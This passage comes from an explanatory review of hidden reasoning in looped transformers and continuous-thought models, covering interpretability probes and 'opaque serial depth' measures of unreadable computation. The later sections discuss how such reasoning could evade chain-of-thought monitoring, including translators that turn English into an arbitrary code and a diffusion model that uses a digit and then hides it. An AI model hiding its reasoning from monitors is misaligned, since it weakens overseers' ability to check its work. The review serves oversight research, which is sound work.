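The size of the problem therefore depends almost entirely on L, and the theorem does not show that trained models have an L above 1. Because L is the most that a step can stretch an error, the formula should in general give an upper limit, not an exact value. The matching theorem for written reasoning, that small errors never change the final token, is nearly true by definition, since it considers only errors too small to change any token along the way. In practice, a model that writes a wrong number also carries that mistake forward.

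Zou, Xiong and Liu use the result to explain why Coconut did worse than written reasoning on GSM8K but better on ProsQA, a path-finding test. They argue that hidden vectors are good for exploring, because the model doesn't have to commit to one option, but bad for exact calculation. Their explanation for ProsQA is weak, because most of Coconut's lead there came from its staged training, not from the hidden thoughts. They also claim that hidden reasoning requires staged training, but CODI was trained in a single stage and did better than Coconut on GSM8K. At most, the claim applies to Coconut's own training objective.

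Rounding error remains a plausible reason for the GSM8K gap. It should matter less in a looped transformer that receives the question again at every iteration and whose block moves nearby states closer together, because each iteration then shrinks the errors left by the previous one.

### Small recursive puzzle solvers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, one of two small networks from 2025 that took looping to an extreme, has 27 million parameters. Built by Sapient Intelligence, it solves puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and the ARC-AGI grids, where a solver has to infer a rule from a few worked examples. One recurrent module updates slowly and another quickly, and an outer loop passes the state back in to refine the answer. Sapient reported about 40% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark after training on roughly 1,000 examples and credited the two-speed design.

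The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested that explanation by removing parts of the system. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the system did almost as well. The outer loop mattered far more, mainly during training, when the model's answer is scored after each round of refinement. This repeated scoring raised accuracy from 19% to 39% in the foundation's tests, while the two-speed design added about three points.

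*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) removes the hierarchy from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87% on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, where the larger Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 55%.

These results are good evidence that a very small set of weights can support long chains of inference. They are weaker evidence of this on ARC-AGI puzzles, because both models learn a separate vector for each puzzle from its worked examples. Neither can attempt a new puzzle without more training, so part of what looks like reasoning at test time is information about that puzzle already stored in the weights.

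## What happens to the answer between the first iteration and the last?

A benchmark score reflects only the state after the last iteration, so it doesn't show whether the model had the answer much earlier, or had it and then lost it. Researchers have to read the intermediate states to find out.

### Reading a state and changing it

The simplest method is to stop the loop early and apply the model's readout to the unfinished state. Researchers call this the logit lens, after logits, the scores that the readout gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. If a looped model solved the locker puzzle at one lookup per iteration, its readout after two iterations would favour "6", since the trail goes from locker 3 to 11 and then to 6.

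However, training may fit the readout only to the final state, so the readout can misread earlier states. A probe avoids this problem. It is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's hidden states to predict something researchers already know, such as the second locker on the trail. If the probe works on new puzzles, a simple calculation can extract the second locker from the state. A tuned lens combines the two methods by learning a small correction for each depth and then applying the model's own readout to the corrected state.

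A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test for use, researchers apply activation patching: they run the model on two puzzles, copy part of the hidden state from the first run into the second partway through, and let the second run finish. If the second run then ends at the first puzzle's locker, the copied state must have determined the answer.

### Following the trail in a small model

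In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models on a task almost identical to the locker puzzle. Each prompt lists sixteen numbered nodes and where each one leads, in shuffled order, and asks which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. The main model runs a block of four layers eight times. The loss depends only on the text read out after the last iteration, so training doesn't directly teach the model to represent the intermediate nodes.

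The model represented the nodes anyway. On questions with eight hops, probes found them in order, at roughly one more per iteration. The first hop took about two iterations, and the model caught up later by making two hops in one iteration. A model with an eight-layer block that ran four times made several hops per iteration. Sesodia and colleagues also probed three copies of a model with a two-layer block that ran sixteen times, which differed only in the random seed used for training. Two of the copies made about one hop per iteration, finished by the twelfth iteration and then stayed where they were. In the third, the probes never found nodes two to seven, but the model still reached the right answer by the tenth iteration.

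All five copies of an ordinary transformer with 32 distinct layers failed the task at the learning rate where all five copies of the looped model succeeded. At a lower rate, four of the five ordinary copies succeeded, but they differed internally from the looped model. On a four-hop question, the probes found nothing beyond the starting node in the first 25 layers, then found the remaining nodes between layers 26 and 30.

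In one copy of the main model, the logit lens also tracked the walk. When the loop stopped after iteration 4, the readout gave the node at hop 4 a probability of 0.53, and by iteration 7 it gave the node at hop 7 a probability of 1.00. On the trail from locker 3, this would mean "2" after four iterations and "5" after seven, which are correct intermediate steps but not the answer to a question about eight slips. Each node disappeared from the readout as soon as the walk had passed it, but a probe could still find it for about two more iterations.

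Sesodia and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same list of nodes but different starting points, and patched the state at the answer position from the first run into the second. In two of three copies of the model, the second run always finished the first run's walk if the patch came after the second iteration or later. In the third copy, this happened only from the sixth iteration on. The state therefore controls where the walk ends. Most copies failed a stricter test, in which the two prompts had different lists. A model that simply stored its current node should have carried on from the patched node using the second prompt's list, but only one copy in five did this.

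The pace also varies between models with identical designs. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) compared models that differed only in their random seed, tracking the most common position at the readout on cycles of ten nodes. In several models, this position advanced one node per loop. In one, it advanced two nodes per loop for four loops and then stopped, and in another it barely moved until the sixth loop, when it jumped seven nodes. A model may still be computing in its hidden state during a loop when its readout doesn't change, so the readout of the model that jumped doesn't reliably show when it computed its answer.

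### The search for steps in Huginn

Step-by-step reasoning has been much harder to find in a language model trained on ordinary text. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for it in Huginn, using sums such as 2 × 3 + 1. They instructed the model to answer without writing any working and ran 16 iterations. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should rise towards the top of the readout's ranking before the final result, 7.

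Lu and colleagues got different results depending on which layer of Huginn's repeated block they decoded and how. When they applied the plain logit lens to the output of the fourth and last layer, they got words like "friendships" and "impulse", but they got digits when they first passed the same state through Huginn's two closing layers. For the first layer, the plain lens gave digits and the closing layers gave words like "clarification". The team therefore used the plain lens on the third layer and the closing layers on the fourth.

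They then followed 67 sums with single-digit results that Huginn answered correctly. Both the intermediate and the final result climbed the ranking quickly in the first few iterations, with the final result generally ahead. In most examples, the two swapped places around the sixth iteration, which could mean that Huginn re-evaluated its answer using the intermediate result. Lu and colleagues left this question for later work. On GSM8K, again without written working, accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 iterations to 4.9% with 32 and then levelled off. With written working, it was 24.9% under strict marking. They found little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning but did not rule it out.

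Sesodia and colleagues suggest several reasons why the two studies disagree. Lu and colleagues used readouts but no trained probes, and in the small models the logit lens tracked every hop in only one copy for each number of iterations, while probes found every hop in most copies. Huginn was also trained with a random number of iterations, which gave it less pressure to settle on a fixed number of steps per iteration. The sums may also be too short, because two operations could fit into a single pass through the block, as several hops did in the eight-layer model, leaving no sequence across iterations to find. Finally, Huginn got only 19% of these sums right, so it is an odd choice for studying how a model does them.

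### What the readout leaves out

A hidden state can hold an answer that the readout doesn't show. The clearest measurements come from Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*. They trained looped models on invented biographies, as Zhu and colleagues did for Ouro, and measured after each loop how much of a fact they could read from the state. Their measure is

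M(t) = H₀ − CE(t)

where H₀ is the number of bits needed to specify the fact and CE(t) is the prediction error in bits after loop t. A birth city chosen from 200 takes 7.64 bits. If M is 7.64, the reading is perfect, if M is 0 it is no better than guessing evenly, and if M is negative it is worse than that.

After the first loop, the models' own readouts did worse than guessing in all eight configurations, scoring between −94 and −1.2 bits. A tuned lens applied to the same states scored between −0.6 and 5.3 bits, so in some of these models the state already held a good part of the fact, although the model's own readout did not show it. Because the lens has to be trained, it might have learned the biographies itself, so Massoli and colleagues tested it on people whom the model had memorised but the lens had never seen. It worked nearly as well on them, but did worse than guessing on people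 whom the model had never seen.

The facts became readable later when the model had more of them to store. With 8 loops, the average reading reached 95% of its final value after 3.9 loops for 20,000 people, 5.5 for 50,000 and 6.7 for 100,000, though the final readings were almost identical. This delay comes from the training. Massoli and colleagues trained matching models with a loss at every loop and a separate normalisation step for each loop's readout, and in all eight configurations those models gave the facts almost perfectly after the first loop. Training that scores only the last loop doesn't reward earlier answers, so a fact that appears at loop 7 may have been available at loop 1 if the same architecture had been trained differently.

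Massoli and colleagues also studied chains of facts, in models that Kohli and colleagues had trained. Probes found the intermediate entities in the right order. To test whether the model used these entities, Massoli and colleagues changed the state at a single token position in ten-fact questions, replacing only the part that the probe relied on to tell entities apart. With replacements at iterations two to five, the model gave the answer that followed from the new entity in 79–97% of cases, 68 to 82 percentage points more often than with random changes of the same size. When the replacement held the same entity, reached through different facts, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. The state at that position seems to record which entity the chain has reached and hardly anything about how it got there.

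The readout of such a model may show none of this. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, retrained a looped model with 30 million parameters, a four-layer block and 2,000 facts about 200 entities, using a published recipe that appears to be the same one. By a criterion fixed in advance, the intermediate entities did not appear at the readout at any iteration. The final answer appeared suddenly, typically reaching the top of the ranking after the first iteration for questions with one fact and after the fourth for questions with ten. At that iteration, the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens typically changed by 5.8 to 8.0 logits, compared with 0.2 or less at other iterations. A change of 6 logits multiplies the odds between two tokens by about 400.

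The patching experiments show that the model was already working through the chain before the fourth iteration, although the readout alone suggests that it made no progress until then and guessed the whole chain at once. Lam-Muir's single-author study covers one small artificial world, and both of its training runs used the same seed, but its result matches what Massoli and colleagues found with better tools.

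Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, identified a different blind spot, which concerns the size of the state. Most readouts first rescale the state to a standard length, so the prediction depends only on its direction. If H is the state and r the rescaling, then

r(αH) = r(H) for any α > 0

and the loss at that loop gives training no reason to keep H small. The loop itself usually adds an update to the state, so the length can keep growing unseen. In models of 44 million and 129 million parameters trained with a loss at every loop, the final states reached average lengths of about 39,000 and 56,000. When Sharma and Vu added a penalty on length, these fell to 17 and 22.

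The longer the state, the less an update of a given size can turn it. If the state has length 100 and the loop adds a vector of length 10 at right angles, the direction changes by 5.7 degrees. If the state has length 10,000, the same update turns it by 0.06 degrees. The models with very long states gave nearly the same predictions after one loop as after four, while the models with controlled lengths kept improving. So a prediction may stop changing because the model has finished working on the problem or because its state has grown too long for further updates to matter, and a halting rule based on convergence can't distinguish the two cases.

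Probes can also pick up information in a hidden state that is already available in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict, from the first 48 tokens of a looped model's written reasoning, whether its eventual answer would be right. The probes could predict this before the model had stated an answer. But a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens predicted correctness about as well when comparing different questions, so much of the signal was already in the text.

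### Whether continuous thoughts do the reasoning

The same question arises for models that feed a hidden state back as their next input. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason either in writing or with five continuous thoughts in the style of Coconut. They then tested each model by replacing its reasoning with the reasoning it had produced for another question. A model that relies on its reasoning should do much worse after this swap. The results below are from MMLU, the multi-subject exam.

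| Model | Written steps: accuracy before and after | Answers changed | Continuous thoughts: accuracy before and after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

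Replacing the models' thoughts with thoughts from another question made little difference to their results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts act as placeholders and that the base model works out the answer directly. That seems right for these models on MMLU. But many MMLU questions test knowledge and take few reasoning steps, and the models had learned to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles, so the experiment can't show what the thoughts would do on a problem that needs them.

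Arithmetic is a better test. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* replaced one of the six thoughts in Coconut and CODI models with a vector of zeros and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, the answer changed for 10–20% of problems or more in several of the models, often most when the replaced thought was in the middle of the sequence. On CommonsenseQA, which has everyday multiple-choice questions, the rate stayed mostly below 10%. Answers changed less often with larger base models. Models don't normally receive a vector of zeros, so some answers may have changed because the input was unfamiliar and not because a particular result was lost. Still, Coconut also did far worse on GSM8K when Wang, Vu and colleagues replaced its thoughts with pure noise.

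The same experiments suggest that continuous thoughts don't form a simple chain. In a model that writes out its reasoning, changing one step mainly affects the next. In the Coconut and CODI models, the effect of a change often skipped several steps, and in Coconut an early thought often affected the last one directly.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained small Coconut and CODI models on arithmetic and two kinds of logic problem, then ended the latent phase after zero to five of the usual six thoughts. On the logic problems, the models mostly gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six, as the ProsQA results of Hao and colleagues would suggest. On arithmetic, the models needed some thoughts but often reached their final answer well before the sixth.

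Dilgren and Wiegreffe then looked for the correct working inside the thoughts. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The working is 30, then 40, then 70, and all three numbers appear among the likely tokens when they apply the readout to the model's thoughts. When they also allowed starting numbers from the question, they recovered a complete correct solution in 71–93% of the cases the models got right and 24–36% of those they got wrong. Where the models need their thoughts, they seem to use them for roughly the steps a person would write down. The method can only find solutions the researchers already know, so it is much less useful for working out why a model went wrong.

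All of these models are small by current standards, and the thoughts seem to matter most for weak models on arithmetic. A thought that is only a placeholder on one task can contribute to the answer on another, so the number of thoughts alone doesn't show how much reasoning took place.

### Past the trained number of iterations

Users can run a looped model for more iterations than it ran in training. Huginn's accuracy then stays level, Kohli and colleagues' models solve somewhat longer chains, and Ouro gets worse. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, measured the decline and looked for its cause.

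Viakhirev and colleagues asked Ouro to evaluate small logic circuits, which have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The larger Ouro scored 53.0% after one loop, 64.2% after the four loops it was trained with, and 58.3% after 32. Ouro rescales its state between loops, using the same step that prepares the state for the readout. Huginn does this only once, at the end. They suspected this difference might explain why some models can run for longer, so they removed the rescaling between loops from Ouro.

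Accuracy fell to zero at four loops, far worse than guessing. After a few loops, the readout spread its probability over nearly the whole vocabulary, and by loop 32 it favoured a single token that wasn't one of the two possible answers. A probe read the answer from these states with 55.6% accuracy, close to the 51.9% it reached with shuffled labels, so both the readout and the state had lost the answer. In the unmodified model, the probe scored 67.4% and the model itself 64.2%.

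Training models from scratch gave the opposite result to the one above, which looks like strong evidence that rescaling keeps a loop stable. Viakhirev and colleagues trained small models with 19 million parameters on the same kind of task, using four loops. They trained 16 with rescaling between loops and 16 without. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Loops run | With rescaling | Without rescaling |
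|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 71.3 | 94.8 |
| 4 (as in training) | 96.3 | 99.9 |
| 8 | 77.2 | 99.7 |
| 16 | 61.8 | 98.1 |
| 32 | 58.4 | 93.2 |

The models with rescaling work well at the depth they trained at and poorly at shallower or deeper ones. Removing the rescaling broke Ouro because its readout was trained on states from a loop that rescales. Retraining only the readout recovered about a third of the lost accuracy in the small models, and retraining the last layer of the block as well recovered all of it.

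Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that the models without rescaling last longer because their states grow. As a state gets longer, each update changes its direction less, so the loop settles. They didn't measure the updates directly, but the states of these models grew by a factor of 4.8 over the loops, compared with 1.5 for the models with rescaling. Sharma and Vu treat this same mechanism as a fault. Growth protects an answer the model already has, but it also prevents the model from improving it. How much growth is desirable probably depends on how many loops the user wants to be useful.

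A model that runs for more iterations than it did in training won't necessarily continue the same calculation. If it learned to make two hops in each of four iterations, then in four extra iterations it might make eight more hops, or it might keep the answer it already had. Sesodia and colleagues didn't test this.

### Using an early guess to correct a late one

Even within the trained number of iterations, some predictions get worse before the loop ends. Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, tracked the readout's top two candidates for each token through all 32 of Huginn's iterations as it solved GSM8K problems. For most tokens, the gap between the two candidates grew steadily. For about 10–15%, the model became confident early and then lost confidence, sometimes because it was correcting a mistake and sometimes because it was making one. These "hard" tokens were often numbers, arithmetic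 operators, or words such as "So" that begin a new step of reasoning. Replacing random hard tokens in correct solutions made 52.9% of the solutions wrong, compared with 31.3% when other tokens were replaced.

Their method, LoopCD, uses the early predictions to adjust the final ones. It scores each candidate token v as

s(v) = log p_final(v) − λ · log p_early(v)

and picks the next token according to these scores. The constant λ sets how strongly the early prediction counts against a token. Suppose the final iteration gives "7" a probability of 0.45 and "9" a probability of 0.40, while an early iteration gave them 0.6 and 0.2. With λ = 0.3, "7" scores −0.65 and "9" scores −0.43, so the model now writes "9". In general, the leading token loses its place to a rival only if its early lead, measured in logits, was more than 1/λ times its final lead. With λ = 0.3, that is about 3.3 times. A token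 whose lead grew during the loop is therefore safe.

On GSM8K, LoopCD raised Huginn's accuracy from 33.2% to 36.6% and the smaller Ouro's from 78.7% to 81.1%, with almost no extra computation. For Huginn, the eighth iteration worked best as the early prediction. Later iterations helped less, and by the twentieth the method did slightly worse than no adjustment. When Yu and colleagues applied the method only to hard tokens, 10.7% of the total, it still gave most of the gain.

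LoopCD assumes that early confidence which later fades was misplaced, so it pushes the early favourite further down. This would make the results worse if Huginn often favoured the right token early and then moved away from it. The gains suggest that the early favourite is wrong more often than right in the cases where the adjustment changes the outcome, though Huginn may still lose some right answers.

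### Whether an answer that is right stays right

The usual ways of reporting accuracy make it hard to see when a model loses a correct answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* counts a problem as solved after k thoughts if the model was right at any point up to k, so its accuracy curve can never fall. An ordinary accuracy curve can fall, but it shows only the net change. For example, Huginn's accuracy on the ARC challenge set is flat between 32 and 1,024 iterations, which could mean that the same questions stay right throughout or that equal numbers of questions become right and wrong.

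A fall in accuracy gives the minimum share of questions on which a model went from right to wrong. In the small models with rescaling, accuracy dropped from 96.3% at 4 loops to 58.4% at 32, so on average the models must have lost the right answer to at least 37 questions in every 100. For the larger Ouro, the minimum is 5.9 in every 100. With only two possible answers, some of these were lucky guesses. Even the small models without rescaling lost at least 6 in every 100 by loop 32.

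Models that settle are less likely to lose a correct answer once they reach it. In Lam-Muir's experiment, the correct answer reached the top of the ranking for 334 questions, and the reported rates imply that it dropped from the top for only about 4 of them within the window the study checked. The experiment used a small model on an artificial task, under conditions close to its training.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe recorded both the first point at which a model gives its final answer and the point from which its answer never changes again. The two can differ. In one of their examples, Baldur collects 5 pails of water each morning and 6 each afternoon, and each pail holds 5 litres. The model answers 85 with no thoughts or one thought, 55 (the correct answer) with two, 165 with three, and 55 again from four onwards. The model was trained to use six thoughts, so even within its training range, being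 right after n steps doesn't guarantee being right after n + 1.

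## In what unit should unwritten thinking be counted?

In the Baldur example, "two thoughts" meant two hidden states fed back through an ordinary transformer. Two iterations of Huginn run through eight layers, and two loops of the larger Ouro run through 96. To compare what such models can work out, researchers need a unit that means the same thing in all of them. The candidates are written tokens, forward passes, total computation, elapsed time, and serial depth, which is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another.

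### Tokens, passes, operations and seconds

Written tokens are the easiest to count because only the output is needed, but the count leaves out everything a model does between tokens. Counting forward passes includes continuous thoughts but treats every pass as equal. One pass runs through 26 layers in series in the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family and 62 in the largest. The user of a looped model can often make a pass even longer.

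Total computation, usually measured in arithmetic operations, covers loops, thoughts and written tokens. However, it counts operations that run in parallel the same as operations that must run one after another. A model does at least a hundred times as much arithmetic on a 100,000-token document as on a 1,000-token one, but it can do hardly any more steps in sequence. By this measure, Sheffield and colleagues estimate that a standard model and a deeply recurrent one do similar amounts of unreadable computation, because one pass over a full context already takes an enormous number of operations.

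People usually measure their own thinking in time, as with a chess clock. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the time a computation takes is proportional to its serial depth if there is one processor for every simple operation. Real hardware is limited, so the number of seconds also depends on the chip, the quality of the code and how many users share the machine. If a company installed chips that ran twice as fast, all its models would know more "within one second", even though the models had not changed.

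Serial depth doesn't change with the hardware, but it leaves out width. A model that follows the trails from all sixteen lockers at once can have the same serial depth as one that follows a single trail, though it does far more work.

### One question, four models

The locker question shows how much the count depends on the unit. Suppose each lookup takes four layers in series, so following eight slips takes 32 layers. Suppose also that four models with layers of the same size all answer correctly. The first has 16 layers, writes "2" halfway along the trail and reads it back. The second runs a four-layer block eight times. The third has 16 layers and feeds back one hidden state, as Coconut does. The fourth is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers. The last column of the table gives the number of layer applications for a 100-token question, where one application is one layer running at one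 token position.

| Model | Written intermediate results | Forward passes | Layers in series | Longest unwritten run of layers | Layer applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, writes "2" | 1 | 2 | 32 | 16 | 1,616 |
| 4-layer block, run eight times | 0 | 1 | 32 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 16 layers, feeds back a hidden state | 0 | 2 | 32 | 32 | 1,632 |
| 32 ordinary layers | 0 | 1 | 32 | 32 | 3,200 |

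The looped model and the 32-layer model do about twice as much arithmetic as the others because they run all 32 layers at every position in the question. The two 16-layer models run 16 layers over the question and then 16 more at only one or two new positions. Total computation and the number of forward passes therefore both differ between models that chain equally many steps.

Only the count of layers in series treats all four models alike, so it is the fairest unit for comparing how much chained work leads to the answer "12". Someone who oversees the models cares instead about how much of that work leaves nothing to read. The longest unwritten run is a better measure of that, and it separates the model that writes "2" from the other three.

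The figure of 32 layers depends on how these models solve the problem. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues note that much of machine learning consists of finding shortcuts that solve a problem in fewer steps than the obvious method. A model that had learned to join routes would need four rounds to cover eight slips. At four layers per round, the 16-layer model could answer without writing anything first. But shortcuts can reduce the number of steps only so far, as Liu and colleagues also say, and widening a network does not overcome the limits of a fixed number of layers.

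### Circuits with readable nodes

Counting layers works in the table because the layers are identical. In real models, an attention layer involves more steps than a simple linear one, and engineers can reasonably disagree about whether a normalisation step counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid this problem by breaking the whole network into a circuit. Each node, called a gate, does one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

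Adding eight numbers has depth 3 because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. A layer of four units that reads four inputs has depth 4: one step to multiply by the weights, two to add the four products and one for the nonlinear function. Attention adds up contributions from every earlier token, so its depth grows only logarithmically with the length of the text.

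To calculate opaque serial depth, the researchers mark some nodes in the circuit as readable, including the question and the final answer. From each readable node, they trace the circuit back until every path reaches another readable node, and measure the depth of that part. The largest of these depths is the opaque serial depth. A long written solution is one large circuit, in which copies of the network feed their outputs into later copies. Because every written token is a readable node, no unreadable stretch is longer than a single pass, however long the solution is.

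Strictly, the depth of a network is that of its shallowest equivalent circuit. Nobody can search through all the candidates, so researchers count the steps in one equivalent circuit, which gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out these bounds by hand for Gemma 3, where T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Bound | Bound for the longest text it accepts |
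|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 26 | 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T | 4,490 |
| 4 billion | 34 | 6,036 + 10 · log₂ T | 6,206 |
| 12 billion | 48 | 8,482 + 16 · log₂ T | 8,754 |
| 27 billion | 62 | 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the length of the text adds just 8 steps to the smallest model, partly because 22 of its 26 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens.

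The team also wrote a program that calculates such bounds automatically. It takes seconds instead of hours and gives results about 28% higher. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a small part of the network. The bound was 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters, and the team concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. The comparison is loose, because the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and the team measured it on a much shorter text. Gemma's bound is 2.75 times as large overall, but 1.6 times as large per layer.

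Architecture can affect opaque depth far more than size does. If nobody can read continuous thoughts, each one adds a full pass to the opaque depth. A recurrent network that carries a hidden state from each token to the next adds at least one step per token. A model that stores unreadable memories and reads them back in later conversations has no fixed limit on its opaque depth, since each memory can build on the last.

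### What counts as text

All of these figures depend on which nodes count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to whoever does the calculation, but suggest two ways to make it. One is to test whether people can use a node's contents to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to ask whether training pushed those contents towards human language.

Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turn the second idea into a definite rule. They call a node natural-language-rooted if it meets these conditions:

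- Pretraining taught the model to produce material that people can understand at that node. Code, images and audio count as well as prose.
- The node can output only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning, such as the one that ends a text.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats those tokens as a different kind of data.

They also point out that, under these conditions, training must not pass its error signal back through the node from later to earlier computation.

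Coconut fails because its thoughts are vectors that can take any value and training backpropagates through them. In a full-bandwidth transformer, the written tokens may well be natural-language-rooted, but the hidden state travels alongside them, so a path runs from the first pass to the last that bypasses the text. In both designs, the opaque depth is roughly the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of steps. Invented tokens also fail, since they have no meaning when training starts.

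The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could take a model that reasons in hidden states and insert two trained networks between its steps, one to translate the hidden state into English and another to translate the English back. Every intermediate result would then look like text. But if training rewards the translators for recovering the hidden state exactly, the English can become an arbitrary code for it, so it doesn't count as readable under the rule.

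The Redwood team's circuits have slightly different gates, each of which can be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one. For an ordinary transformer, they give this approximation:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in a hidden state and S is the length of the text. If the four locker models have d = 1,024 and S = 1,024, each layer has a depth of 40 + 10 + 17 = 67. The model that writes "2" has an opaque depth of about 1,072, and the other three have about 2,144.

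Depth figures depend heavily on the choice of gates. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Sheffield and colleagues get a bound of 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490. Their rules let a single gate do work that the other rules split among several, and they looked harder for steps that could run in parallel. Figures from different teams are therefore not directly comparable. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way.

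### Slow growth, with two exceptions

Across models with public weights, the Redwood measure rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. Under the usual advice for scaling models, the number of active parameters grows with the square root of training computation, so depth grows with its eighth root. Training computation for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends hold, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), about 1.22, each year and double every three to four years. A looped transformer that ran all its layers twice would double its depth at once.

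No public model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 on this measure. OpenAI has compared the depth of its newest models with that of GPT-4, which suggests that developers already find the concept useful.

Two recent models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are much deeper than their layer counts suggest. Kimi-K3 uses a type of attention that passes a running state along the text, and Sheffield and colleagues consider its extra depth a modest reason for concern. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extra depth to a flaw in their measure. Each of its 61 layers runs two iterative normalisation procedures with a depth of about 100 each, for a total of about 12,200. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do hidden reasoning. Leaving these procedures out shortens the longest path by 25%.

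### What the measure leaves out on purpose

Sheffield and colleagues want developers to be able to calculate a model's depth before training it, from its design, the training plan and its intended use. Ordinary training therefore can't change the result. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as natural-language-rooted. Training a model to do several written steps in one pass doesn't raise its depth either, even though the model then writes down less of its reasoning.

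The team considered requiring the text to stay legible. They decided against it, partly because the requirement would give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate record. They also wanted a measure that doesn't depend on the outcome of training.

Depth also doesn't distinguish a single recurrent model from a large group of them that exchange hidden states, even though the group can do vastly more unreadable computation at a similar depth. For this case, the team proposes a second measure, the total computation of any system whose parts communicate without readable text. Agents that exchange written messages don't count as one such system, and their messages don't add to the depth.

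Redwood Research has also asked AI companies to publish policies on architectures that might hide more reasoning, with opaque serial depth as the starting point. Companies would also say what evidence from stress tests would convince them that such an architecture doesn't make a model harder to monitor.

### A model that writes 256 tokens at once

The amount of unwritten thinking counted in Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma can depend heavily on one decision about what is readable. Ordinary language models write from left to right, but DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. At each step, it predicts every token in the block, keeps the predictions it is confident about and replaces the rest with random tokens. It then adds the finished block to the text and starts the next one.

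Each step passes to the next the current block of tokens, which anyone can read, and a vector for each position. The vector is the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so it can represent several candidate tokens at once.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated two bounds on DiffusionGemma's opaque depth, using the same weights and computation for both. If the vectors count as unreadable, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the bound for Gemma 4, the matching ordinary model. If they count as readable, it is 23,571, only 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

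The team then tested whether the vectors carry anything that words couldn't. They reduced each vector to its likeliest tokens, keeping either the top eight or only those with a probability above 3%. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science.

They also compared the remaining tokens with the finished text on 800 chat prompts. Under the 3% rule, more than 85% of the tokens matched the final text even at the first step. A token matched if it was the same as, or similar in meaning to, the final word at that position or up to ten positions away. This test is generous, since around a thousand tokens could qualify at each position, but that is still a tiny part of the vocabulary. Under the top-eight rule, many late tokens matched nothing, probably because the model had already settled on one word and the other seven were noise.

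The finished text can still leave out something that the model needed. In one test, Engels and colleagues asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on the earlier ones, with "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. DiffusionGemma sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". On a set of standard tests, though, a second model could detect facts about DiffusionGemma's reasoning from its output about as well as it could for Gemma 4. The answers in those tests were several blocks long, and the model writes blocks in order, so a model that reasoned within one large block could be harder to monitor.

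Under the Redwood rule, DiffusionGemma has high opaque depth, because pretraining on human text didn't give its vectors their meaning. The disagreement is mostly about what the number is for. The lower figure relies on tests of this particular model's internal states. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the vectors much harder to read, so someone would have to repeat the tests after each round of training. The higher figure doesn't need any tests, so it suits decisions about which models to build. For judging what DiffusionGemma does now, the lower figure seems more accurate.

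### How much of the depth a model uses

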